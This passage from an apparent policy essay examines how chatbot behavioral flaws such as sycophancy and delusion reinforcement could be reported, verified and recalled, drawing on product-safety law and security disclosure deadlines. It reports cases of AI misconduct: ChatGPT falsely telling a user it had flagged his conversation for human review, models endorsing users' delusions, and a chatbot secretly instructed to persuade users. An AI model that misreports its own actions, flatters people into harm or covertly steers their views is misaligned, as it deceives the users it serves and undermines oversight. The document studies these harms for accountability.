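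The regulations also list the kinds of information a company must weigh, including customer complaints, lawsuits, test results and its own safety-related design changes. If these rules had covered ChatGPT, OpenAI's decision on Sunday, April 27, 2025 to withdraw HH would have been a reason to consider reporting. OpenAI would have had ten working days, until May 9, to decide whether to tell a regulator that GG, the version still in service, was also too agreeable. It could have argued that the evidence of injury was thin, but it would have had to examine that evidence.

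A developer could not escape such a duty by promising little. According to the CPSC's recall handbook, quoted in *CPSC Gets Aggressive about Failure to Report* (In Compliance Magazine), a product can have a reportable defect even if the company made and sold it exactly as intended. This is an advantage over Cattell and colleagues' proposed procedure, which requires a reporter to show that the model departed from its stated purpose. A company deciding whether a defect is a substantial hazard considers the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products in circulation, and the severity and likelihood of injury. A model with hundreds of millions of users could present a substantial hazard even if it harmed very few of them.

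The *Consumer Product Safety Act*, as compiled by Congress in 2025, allows prison sentences for people who knowingly and willfully fail to report. In 2023, a federal jury convicted two Gree USA executives of failing to report promptly that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire. Cases like this help explain why the attorneys general want AI companies to name a responsible executive.

Vehicle law gives a reluctant manufacturer more time to report, because the five-day deadline runs only from when it determines that a defect exists. NHTSA can argue that the company should have reached that conclusion earlier. Congress also reduced the agency's dependence on the manufacturer's judgment after a series of deaths involving Firestone tires in 2000. Large carmakers now have to send NHTSA quarterly data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, and the agency looks for patterns itself.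 Similar reporting would suit behavioral flaws, where each complaint may be weak evidence on its own. A regulator that received counts from several developers could also notice a problem that all their models share.

Neither law currently gives users of an ordinary chatbot this protection. Vehicle law covers software in a car if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, which leaves out a conversation on a phone. The Consumer Product Safety Act is slightly less clear, because it defines a consumer product as an "article" and lawyers can dispute whether a hosted service is one. But the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said in *Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission Delivers Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* that the agency is "not a content regulator" and has no authority over psychological harm. He also excluded physical harm not caused by a product's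 physical characteristics or operation. That would probably exclude even the case of a patient hospitalized because a model praised their decision to stop taking lithium.

Feldman repeated the position in a letter to three senators in February 2026, according to Conventus Law's *What You Need to Know*. A speech and a letter do not bind a court, but they are a good guide to what the CPSC will enforce. The agency also has only one remaining commissioner, who exercises nearly all its authority under a delegation that no court has tested, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*. A House bill from April 2026, the *AI Children's Toy Safety Act*, would regulate chatbots in toys under the Consumer Product Safety Act, but not ChatGPT on a teenager's phone. The attorneys general have therefore modeled their recall on those of an agency that disclaims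 authority over most of the harm described in their letter.

### What a recall could mean for a hosted model

A carmaker can often carry out a recall by sending new software to its cars, as Waymo has done with its driverless taxis. Legally, a recall is a formal acknowledgment of a defect and an obligation to remedy it, and the acknowledgment can come before the remedy. The equivalent for a model would be a dated public notice that describes the flaw and lists every affected version. OpenAI came close to this with HH, but not with GG.

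The developer would then have four main remedies, which it could combine.

Reverting to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with HH, is the quickest fix if a sound version exists. But the earlier version may share the flaw, as GG did, or lack improvements that people now rely on. A developer that wants this option has to keep old versions ready to run and test them for the flaw before switching back.

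Withdrawing a model altogether prevents further harm only where the developer controls access. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, other companies could still build products on it. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot retrieve the copies and can only publish a warning and a corrected version.

A developer can also restrict a model to some users or uses, as OpenAI did when it began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. A developer could instead close a model to minors or limit very long conversations. Governments can also demand restrictions. ABC News reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to shut off two models to users abroad for national security reasons. A carmaker cannot take back cars from one group of owners overnight. But the people at risk from a behavioral flaw are hard to find, since someone in a validation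 spiral may show no distress.

The last remedy is a warning, which the attorneys general want permanently visible on the screen where users type. Users can easily ignore a general statement that the model can produce harmful outputs after the first week. A specific notice would be more useful. For example, the developer could tell everyone who used HH that it approved of risky decisions too readily, and that anyone who changed a medicine after talking to it should call a doctor. Safety engineers usually rely on warnings only for hazards they can't remove, so a warning would be a poor substitute for a repair the developer could make.

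Direct notice to users matters more for a model than for most products. When a family stops using a faulty cot, the danger is over, but a person whom a model has convinced that his colleagues are spying on him still believes it after the developer changes the model. Developers are well placed to send notices because they generally know which accounts used which version. But they may have to search private conversations to find out who was affected, and some recipients will take the notice as proof that the company is hiding the truth. For a widespread flaw, writing to everyone who used the flawed version heavily may be better, because it avoids singling anyone out and may reach relatives who share the account or hear about the notice.

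### Whether a model is enough like a car or a cot

Nobody benefits when a brake fails, but the agreeableness that makes a model dangerous to a manic user may comfort someone who is grieving or help a shy student keep writing. A regulator that treated the whole model as defective could take away a great deal of good to prevent a harm that arises in a small share of conversations.

Product-safety law already deals with products whose useful and dangerous features are the same. The regulations give the example of a knife, which is not defective just because it is sharp, since it has to be sharp to be useful. Under the regulations, companies should weigh a product's usefulness against the nature of the risk, and consider whether the danger is obvious and who is exposed to it. Sycophancy does badly by these criteria. Its danger is less obvious than a knife's, because a user who enjoys being agreed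 with may not recognize flattery as harmful. A model can also be kind without endorsing delusions. OpenAI's October 2025 tests suggest that a developer can reduce the dangerous behavior considerably without withdrawing the model, though they did not measure how much warmth users lost. The variety of uses is therefore a good argument for narrow remedies, but a weak one against a duty to investigate and report.

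The objection from people who value the product, such as those who petitioned OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, is harder to answer. Cole (2025), in *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, recalls the distress of Replika users when the companion chatbot's maker removed a feature. Suddenly losing a model could likewise harm someone who relies on it every day. A developer that acts to prevent delusions will be looking for delusions, and may not count the people who become lonelier or lose a source of support.

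Safety regulators do not normally let customers' affection for a product decide whether it is recalled. Many parents liked Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper that helped babies settle. In April 2019 the company warned parents to stop using it once a baby could roll over, and a week later it recalled about 4.7 million sleepers after more than 30 infant deaths. But the babies had no say, whereas most of GPT-4o's defenders were adults speaking for themselves. An adult's wish to keep a risky product deserves more weight, though not if the flaw helped produce that wish, as it may have for people whom the model had flattered for months, and an outsider can't easily tell which users those are.

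The objection affects how a developer should withdraw a model more than whether it may do so. Unless people are in immediate danger, the developer can give notice, let users save their conversations, offer a less sycophantic model with a similar manner, and have people available to help those who take the change badly. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, which is short for someone who regards the model as a close friend. It could also have told them plainly about the safety problem, since users who hear only that a newer model is better have little reason to accept the loss.

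A hazard doesn't have to threaten everyone equally to count as a product-safety defect. A biscuit containing undeclared peanuts is harmless to most people who eat it, but food companies recall it because they know some customers are allergic. Similarly, the same flattering reply from a model may amuse one person and convince another that he is a prophet, whereas a bad brake is dangerous to any driver. Developers can reasonably say that illness, isolation and the user's own choices contributed to many of the reported injuries. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users can be as sure that some of them are prone to mania or psychosis as a food company is that some of its customers have allergies.

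The comparison helps less with proof. A laboratory can find peanut protein in a biscuit, but no test of a single conversation can establish that the model caused a breakdown that might have happened anyway. A regulator could avoid settling that question for each user by checking how often the model endorses dangerous beliefs in realistic tests, and whether users of one version fare worse than similar users of another. Frequent endorsement or worse outcomes could justify a report under a standard like the CPSC's, which requires a reasonable basis for concern rather than proof that the product injured a particular person.

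## What makes a report credible and where it can be sent

The three positions differ first on the evidence they require. Cattell and colleagues would let a reporter open a case with a single sample. The staff of a bug bounty want a failure they can reproduce reliably. A product-safety regulator asks whether a company's information reasonably supports concern. These standards all raise the question of whether someone outside the company can show that a behavioral flaw exists. An outsider can usually show that a model behaves badly in a certain kind of conversation, but can seldom show how often such conversations take place, because only the developer has that data.

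### What a strong report contains

A strong report lets the developer repeat what the reporter did and judge how much it matters. It contains:

- the model's exact version and the date, because developers often change a model without changing its name
- the access route, such as the website, a phone app, another company's product or the API (the interface through which other software sends messages to the model)
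- the full transcript from the first message, since an excerpt can leave out a request to play a role
- the settings, including custom instructions, stored memories and any system prompt the tester wrote
- the number of trials, including those in which the model behaved well
- the failure rate, and the rule for deciding what counted as a failure
- the harm that happened or could happen, and how the reporter knows about it

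A complaint about Claude could concern any of several versions and modes, and the user could have reached the model through Anthropic's website, its API or a coding tool. But most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. FLARE-AI's standardized file has a field for a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its own logs. For a family, the identifier may be the most valuable item on the form, because the developer can use it to confirm whether the transcript is genuine.

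A single genuine transcript proves that the model can behave as reported under those conditions. It doesn't show how often the model does so, because someone picked the transcript for having gone badly. The developer would receive the same file whether the sender had only one conversation or had a thousand and saved the one bad one.

### How many conversations a tester needs

If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* separate conversations show no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

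A figure from OpenAI shows how quickly this number grows for rare events. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that Altman had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate implies about 560,000 people a week. The estimate counts people who seem unwell however the model answered them, so it is not a failure rate. It also depends on the unit of measurement, since OpenAI found the same signs in only 0.01% of messages. Outsiders cannot check either number. Raicu quotes a warning from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

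| Share of conversations with the event | Chance that 100 random trials show nothing | Trials needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Practically zero | 5 |
| 7% | Under 0.1% | 42 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.07% | 93% | About 4,280 |

If a developer checks a report by running 100 random conversations and sees no failures, it can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

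The top row shows the standard OpenAI sets for hijacked agents in its Safety Bug Bounty, which requires an attack to work at least half the time. A reviewer can check such a report easily, because five attempts will almost always be enough to see the attack succeed. The threshold also suits attacks because they are designed to work. In ordinary conversation, it would exclude nearly every behavioral flaw, including ones that no developer would defend, such as a model encouraging one in ten suicidal users to kill themselves.

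Testers can avoid running thousands of trials by testing only the risky kind of conversation. Suppose that 0.07% of conversations involve a user with delusions, and that the model endorses the delusion in a quarter of them. The overall failure rate is then 0.0175%, or about one conversation in 5,700. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, a tester would need about 17,000 conversations if they sampled at random, but only 11 if they played a deluded user every time.

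The tester who posed as a patient planning to quit lithium found 14 failures in 200 conversations, so the true failure rate for such conversations is probably between 4% and 11%. That estimate is precise enough to act on. The developer's figure is two failures per thousand real conversations about stopping medicine, but the two rates don't conflict because they describe different groups of users.

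Developers also test their own models with deliberately hard conversations, such as the mental health tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. A company that does this has no good reason to reject an outsider's report for using unusual conversations, but it can fairly ask whether real users have conversations like them.

### What tests on long conversations have found

Researchers have begun to run this kind of targeted test over many messages. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another model played the user, following a plan but reacting to each reply, until each side had sent five messages. A separate model then graded the transcript. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review presses for help justifying manipulated test data.

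Grok 4.6 gave in to the user or flattered them without grounds in 26.2% of the 390 scenarios about sycophancy, the lowest rate among the models. GPT-6-Astra did so in 27.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 64.4%. About a third of these failures were severe. Most often, the model dropped a sound position because the user insisted, without offering new evidence.

When Pulipaka and colleagues reran the tests, these rates changed by only three to five percentage points. That weakens the complaint that nobody can reproduce a behavioral flaw, because the failure rate over a few hundred conversations stays about the same even though a particular reply may not recur. The grading model also agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with one another.

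The rates are still weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because the scenarios are invented and deliberately hard. The researchers wrote two drafts of each scenario and, if a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept the draft it failed.

The tests also show why a report should include the settings. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%. A tester who left out that prompt could misstate Gemini's rate by 57 points. The same prompt also made Gemini much colder. Its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% in a separate set of 110 scenarios about responding to a user's feelings. A tester who counts only agreement may therefore steer the developer toward a model that ignores distress.

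Of the failures the grader cited, 94% came after the model's first reply. This is a little less striking than it sounds, because an even spread across the five replies would already put 80% there. But a tester who sends only one message will miss most of the failures these researchers found.

Because invented users may not behave like people in a real crisis, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. For each user message, the researchers gave a newer model the original conversation up to that point, and a grading model judged the reply. Delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Developers have since replaced both models, but the results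 show that the problem persisted after GPT-4o and that some companies had reduced it much more than others.

Longer conversation histories made several behaviors worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once Moore and colleagues included another 350 earlier messages. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 stayed over 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The two tests measured different things on different versions, so neither refutes the other, but they show how much the result depends on whose conversations a tester uses. Moore and colleagues had chats from only 18 people, and their grading model matched human judgments 78% of the time.

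*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an earlier analysis of chats from 19 harmed users, found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and that this was much more common in longer conversations. A relative who sends only the last few pages of a chat may therefore leave out earlier messages that explain those pages.

A developer that reruns a saved conversation may get a milder result even if the report is accurate. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies in the DelusionEval conversations, but when Moore and colleagues reran those conversations with GPT-4o, its rate of delusional behavior was only 50.3%. Part of the drop was predictable, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly. They also suspect that the replay lacked some of the original context, such as ChatGPT's system prompt and its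 memory of earlier chats.

The access route matters for the same reason. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared conversations in which research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand with matching conversations run through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website. Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, a developer that tests the API in response to a complaint about its app may see different behavior from what the app's users see.

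The date of a test can matter just as much. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior through the API. When the team repeated the test in October under the same model name, it found far more helpful behavior than harmful behavior. A report from August would have looked false to anyone who checked it two months later.

### Whether an outsider can show manipulation

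Manipulation is harder to demonstrate than flattery, because the claim is about what happens in someone's mind as well as what the model writes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

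The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. One reason for the gap is that the secretly instructed chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered the subject. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the others.

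A developer should therefore not expect an outsider to prove that a model changed anyone's beliefs. No user or relative could run the kind of study this takes. Velez and colleagues needed a control group and more than 2,500 completed surveys to detect the effect, and even then it was barely distinguishable from zero.

The behavior itself is much easier to find. If a model argues for one side in 3.4% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 97% chance of including at least one example, and questions about jobs or the economy would produce one sooner. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors send a chatbot the same prompts over time and watch for answers that become more political. An auditor would still have to guess which topics to test, and a passing remark about basic income looks harmless until someone compares it with the answers of an unmodified model.

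Users of the secretly instructed version rated it slightly more biased and more inclined to persuade them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and were less willing to keep using it. A difference that small shows up in a survey of thousands, but a developer can learn almost nothing from one user's complaint that a chatbot seems biased. Many similar complaints after an update would be a reason to compare the new version with the old one.

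The experiment is weak evidence about validation spirals. The chatbot had to wait for an opening to mention basic income, whereas a person in a spiral raises the subject and comes back to it every day. An average over thousands of people can also hide severe harm to a few. The open conversation was more like a spiral because it stayed on one subject, but the chatbot pushed against the user's opinion, while in a spiral it would agree.

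### Where a report can go

Someone with good evidence still has to find a place to send it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, mostly as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Nine have some route to publication, and eight share reports with other organizations. Their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they consulted didn't know these channels existed, or couldn't tell which one applied to a given flaw.

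| Reporting form | What it accepts | Fields | Anonymous? | Route to publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | Safety incidents | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 53 | No | No |
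| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 19 | Yes | Yes |

The forms that suit security researchers best are the least likely to accept reports of behavioral flaws. OpenAI's content form is the natural place to report that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, but it doesn't allow anonymous reports or offer a way to publish them, and OpenAI doesn't share them with other organizations. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, accepts almost any report and lets people submit anonymously. But it has no process for passing reports to the developer, so the developer may never see them.

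A family would do best to write to the developer and keep a dated copy, then consider sending a second report to a public database. FLARE-AI is meant to let people send both reports from one form. A researcher who has already published, or is about to, should tell the developer. Companies and coordinators consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for it.

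The clinicians who reviewed chatbot harms for Psychiatric Times (2025) had to rely on anecdotes and press reports because nobody was monitoring these harms systematically. People who have seen psychological effects in themselves or others can now send accounts to the AI Psychological Research Coalition, according to University of Michigan Health's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*. These accounts go to researchers, who may find patterns across patients, but a developer has no notice of the accounts until someone passes them on.

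### How Allan Brooks tried to report his own case

Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Toronto, spent about 300 hours over roughly three weeks in a conversation with ChatGPT of more than a million words. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He was 47 and had no psychiatric history, according to a review of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than 50 times. A rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing it.

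Adler, who had left OpenAI before these events came to light, published an analysis of the whole conversation in October 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Adler's findings. Once Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It then said that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

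None of this was true. ChatGPT cannot start a human review, and it cannot see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation, as Futurism explains. The claims were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wrote to ask whether the company had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

The false claim of escalation is a serious flaw in its own right, because a user who believes that OpenAI has already received a report has less reason to send one. Brooks did contact the company's support staff directly several times, describing the psychological harm in detail and including excerpts from the conversation. By Adler's account, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, including one that explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Support staff did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team, which handles dangerous uses of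 the product.

Brooks's messages would not have met a bounty program's standard because he had only one conversation, no failure rate and no engineering remedy to propose. The 50 reassurances he received are statistically closer to one trial than to 50, since each reply depended on everything before it. A model that had already confirmed the discovery 40 times was likely to do so again.

Brooks's reports were still credible notice because he was reporting harm to himself, he gave specific examples, and OpenAI could look up the rest of the conversation. Adler also found that OpenAI had classifiers (automated tools for labeling text) that could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much, but that their signal didn't reach the people or systems that could have acted on it. A support agent who knew whom to ask could have had the conversation checked without settling whether ChatGPT had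 caused Brooks's breakdown.

OpenAI told Nolan that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the model responds to people in distress. The reply addressed the complaint about the model but not the one about the support desk. Adler advised the company to staff its support teams with people trained for such cases. It would be cheaper to have ChatGPT link users to the real reporting form and tell them it cannot file a report for them.

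The case also shows that a person can get out of a validation spiral and report it. That makes users a better source than the March 2025 emails to OpenAI's executives suggested, at least once they have doubts. Such a person may still be distressed, write at great length and get some details wrong. Support staff should expect this and not treat it as a sign that the report is false.

### A graded test of credible notice

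A graded test would sort reports into leads, credible notice and confirmed flaws. It would require more evidence from people who can gather it, and less when the possible harm is grave. This can avoid the problems of a single standard of proof, which would either shut out families or oblige developers to investigate every complaint about tone.

A lead is a specific complaint with too little evidence to act on alone, such as a screenshot of an overexcited reply. The developer should keep it, group it with similar complaints and tell the sender what else would help. Once a report amounts to credible notice, the developer should retrieve the conversation, rerun it on the same model version through the same route, and search for similar cases. The flaw is confirmed once the developer or an independent tester has found the behavior at a rate too high given the harm it can do.

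| Who reports | What they can reasonably supply | What should count as credible notice |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Version, settings, every trial and a failure rate | A repeatable failure in a kind of conversation that real users plausibly have |
| Clinicians | The course of the illness and other possible causes; transcripts if the patient consents | One grave case with a conversation to examine, or similar accounts of several patients |
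| Users and families | A saved conversation, or enough detail to find it, and what happened afterward | One genuine conversation that plausibly contributed to serious harm |
| Staff | The internal version name, test conversations and company data | A specific objection from someone whose work includes judging the behavior, or data that show a pattern |

Researchers face the strictest requirements because they can repeat their tests and choose which results to send. A researcher who reports 14 failures and leaves out the 186 successes gives the developer a reason to distrust the rest of the report. Clinicians can say when a patient became ill and whether there was an earlier episode, which no transcript will show. But they see only people who became ill, so they can't tell how many others had the same conversations without harm.

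Families need the most latitude in the details their reports must include. A mother may have no access to her son's account and no idea which model he used, but the developer can find the account and the model if she gives a name and a rough date. Her son's privacy may prevent the developer from telling her what it learns about him, but it can still investigate the model's behavior and tell her that it has done so.

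A report doesn't need to include a failure rate to be credible, because the developer can measure that itself. By this test, the Model Behavior team's doubts about HH, the March 2025 emails taken together, and Brooks's messages on their own were all credible notice.

A report that meets this bar is worth checking because the first steps, finding the conversation and running it again a few dozen times, take a large developer little effort. Developers can object that the bar is too low, since many of the 560,000 ChatGPT users a week who show signs of psychosis or mania would have become ill anyway, and some of their relatives will sincerely blame the chatbot. But the same steps can also clear the model, for instance if the full transcript shows that it repeatedly urged the person to see a doctor.

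A developer should require less evidence to investigate a report when the possible harm is greater. It can reasonably wait for a pattern or a measured rate if a user complains that a model gushes over bad poetry. But if a relative sends one genuine conversation in which the model encouraged a suicide, the developer should investigate that day, even if the model never repeats the behavior when staff rerun the conversation 100 times.

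## How quickly a developer should act

Views differ on how quickly a developer should act after credible notice. Cattell and colleagues would keep the security custom of giving the developer time to respond before publication. Google and OpenAI exclude model behavior from bug bounties partly because they doubt that anyone can repair it on a schedule. On the product-safety view, the most urgent deadline is for telling the regulator, and the repair can follow. Software security has the longest experience with deadlines and a fair amount of data on whether vendors meet them.

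### Deadlines in software security

From 2021 until November 2026, Google's Project Zero followed a rule it called 90+30. A vendor had 90 days from the report of a vulnerability to release a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give people time to install it. In one example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day. A vendor that needed more time could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. If attackers were already using the vulnerability, the vendor had seven days instead of 90. Willis (2021), writing for the team, put faster patches first among the policy's goals.

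In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis explained that many flaws are in components that other companies build into their own products, and that those companies were slow to pass on the fixes. The early announcement lets them know to expect a fix.

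Under its new policy of November 13, 2026, Project Zero publishes a vulnerability's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, with no extra 30 days and no grace period. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Besides the speed at which attackers find flaws, Silvanovich argues that they can now work out a vulnerability from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for another month protects nobody. Silvanovich also says that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

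CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a shorter default of 45 days, after which CERT/CC publishes even if there is no patch. CERT/CC considers this deadline hard enough for a large organization to meet and thinks a shorter one wouldn't help. It allows less time for especially serious threats and more for "hard changes", such as a change to the core of an operating system. Retraining a model that hundreds of millions of people use would arguably qualify. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* advises both sides to treat any published deadline as the start of a negotiation.

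### Whether deadlines work

For more than a decade, Project Zero's researchers let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, so Project Zero adopted deadlines, according to its regularly updated FAQ (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 vulnerabilities by the deadline or during the grace period. Of the 1,927 since the grace period began in 2015, vendors fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% in the following two weeks. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years.

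This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and large vendors may have improved for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors fix the bugs it reports before those reported by others, because only Project Zero's reports come with a deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from delaying other fixes.

The team's public tracker shows worse results for 2026. On November 3, Project Zero listed 57 closed reports with a median time to fix of 42 days, but that median excludes the slowest cases, which are still open. The deadline had passed for 46 reports, and vendors had met it for 37 of them (80%). They fixed three more within 101 days, and six remained unfixed. Five of those six concern Google's own Pixel phones or Android, and the oldest two had been open for 231 days. Even with a public deadline, Google's own security researchers had not been able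 to get every Google product fixed on time. In the 2025 list, three fixes took 199 days or more.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the academic paper usually cited for the claim that disclosure speeds up patches, including by Longpre and colleagues. A 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, reanalyzes the data that Arora and colleagues released, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, however, vulnerabilities known to the public stayed unpatched longer than those known only to the vendor. The blogger suspected that researchers report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity with a statistical model, he concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch, with minor flaws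 taking about 90% longer and severe ones about 13% longer.

He called the model's fit very poor, and he also seems to have read its results backwards. The model estimates how readily a patch appears, so a positive number for private reports means that vendors patched those flaws sooner on average. He suspected that vendors fix severe flaws first, and the positive number for severity in the same output fits that suspicion only if positive numbers mean faster patches. His post therefore doesn't support the view that publicity speeds up repairs, though his mistake doesn't count against the original paper. Both analyses concern publicity, and a deadline is only a threat of publicity. The best evidence for deadlines themselves is still Project Zero's own record.

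### Why behavior needs a different clock

A security deadline is a guess about how long an attacker will take to find the same flaw. Silvanovich therefore refuses to base the deadline on severity, because attackers can find a minor bug as easily as a serious one. A behavioral flaw can do harm without anyone looking for it, since users run into it from the day of release. The harm grows with the number of users, the failure rate and the damage each failure can do, so the deadline should depend on severity. The nearest security equivalent is a vulnerability already under attack, for which Project Zero's 90+30 policy allowed seven days.

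The 30 days for users to adopt a fix serve no purpose when a developer runs the model itself and can update it for everyone at once. It is harder for the developer to know when the flaw is fixed. Even with ordinary software, Project Zero often had to write to a vendor several times to agree on whether a bug was fixed. Under its new policy, it avoids the question by publishing on the same day either way. If a model used to praise a dangerous plan in 7% of conversations and now does so in 1%, it is much safer but not fixed in the way that a patched program is. A deadline for correcting a model's behavior is therefore of little use unless someone has first chosen a target rate.

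Because the harm accumulates daily, an early partial fix can prevent more harm than a faster complete repair. Suppose a flaw produces 1,000 bad conversations a day. If the developer does nothing until it completes the repair on day 30, there will be 30,000 bad conversations. If it instead removes 60% of the problem on day 2 and completes the repair on day 60, there will be 2,000 + 58 × 400 = 25,200, even though the repair takes twice as long.

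### What each remedy takes, and what it can break

*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides patching into triage, development, testing, review by a partner company (in some cases), delivery and activation. With a hosted model, the last three stages can be cut to hours. Testing takes a larger share of the time, because a change meant for one behavior can alter others.

The times below are estimates, based mainly on what OpenAI managed in 2025.

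| Remedy | Realistic time | OpenAI's record | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Hours to a day | One night in April 2025 | Warmth and other aspects of tone; may not reach products that supply their own prompt |
| Revert to an earlier version | One to three days, if that version is ready to run | About 24 hours | Recent improvements; the old version may have the same flaw |
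| Add a classifier that blocks or reroutes conversations | Days with an existing classifier, weeks or months with a new one | Classifier training during a collaboration from May to August 2025 | Harmless conversations; users who show no distress go unprotected |
| Retrain | One to several months | About two months from GPT-5's release to its October update | Unrelated skills; willingness to agree when the user is right |
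| Replace the model | Several months to a year | About five months from the first emails to GPT-5 | Users' attachment to the old model; the new one may have flaws of its own |

Changing the system prompt is the quickest remedy, but also the least precise. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a system prompt to make Gemini put accuracy first, it flattered users far less but responded much worse to their feelings. A developer in a hurry can easily overcorrect in this way, so even an overnight change needs a short test for coldness as well as flattery.

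When an event is rare, most of what a classifier flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% of ten million daily conversations involve a user with delusions, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will correctly reroute 6,300 conversations and wrongly reroute nearly 100,000. About 94% of the rerouted conversations will be with novelists, worried relatives and others who didn't need it. That can be acceptable if they only get a slightly more careful model, but not if the service locks their accounts or tells them to seek help.

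Retraining can introduce a new flaw, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did, and a tight deadline for retraining would increase that risk. Replacing a model carries the same risk on a larger scale.

Whatever the remedy, the developer has to retest the model in long conversations. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a repaired model can pass a one-message test and still fail when the user insists. Saved conversations from people who were harmed are useful because they show the pressure building over weeks. The developer should run the old and new versions on the same conversations, through the same app that users have, and repeat its tests of unrelated behavior.

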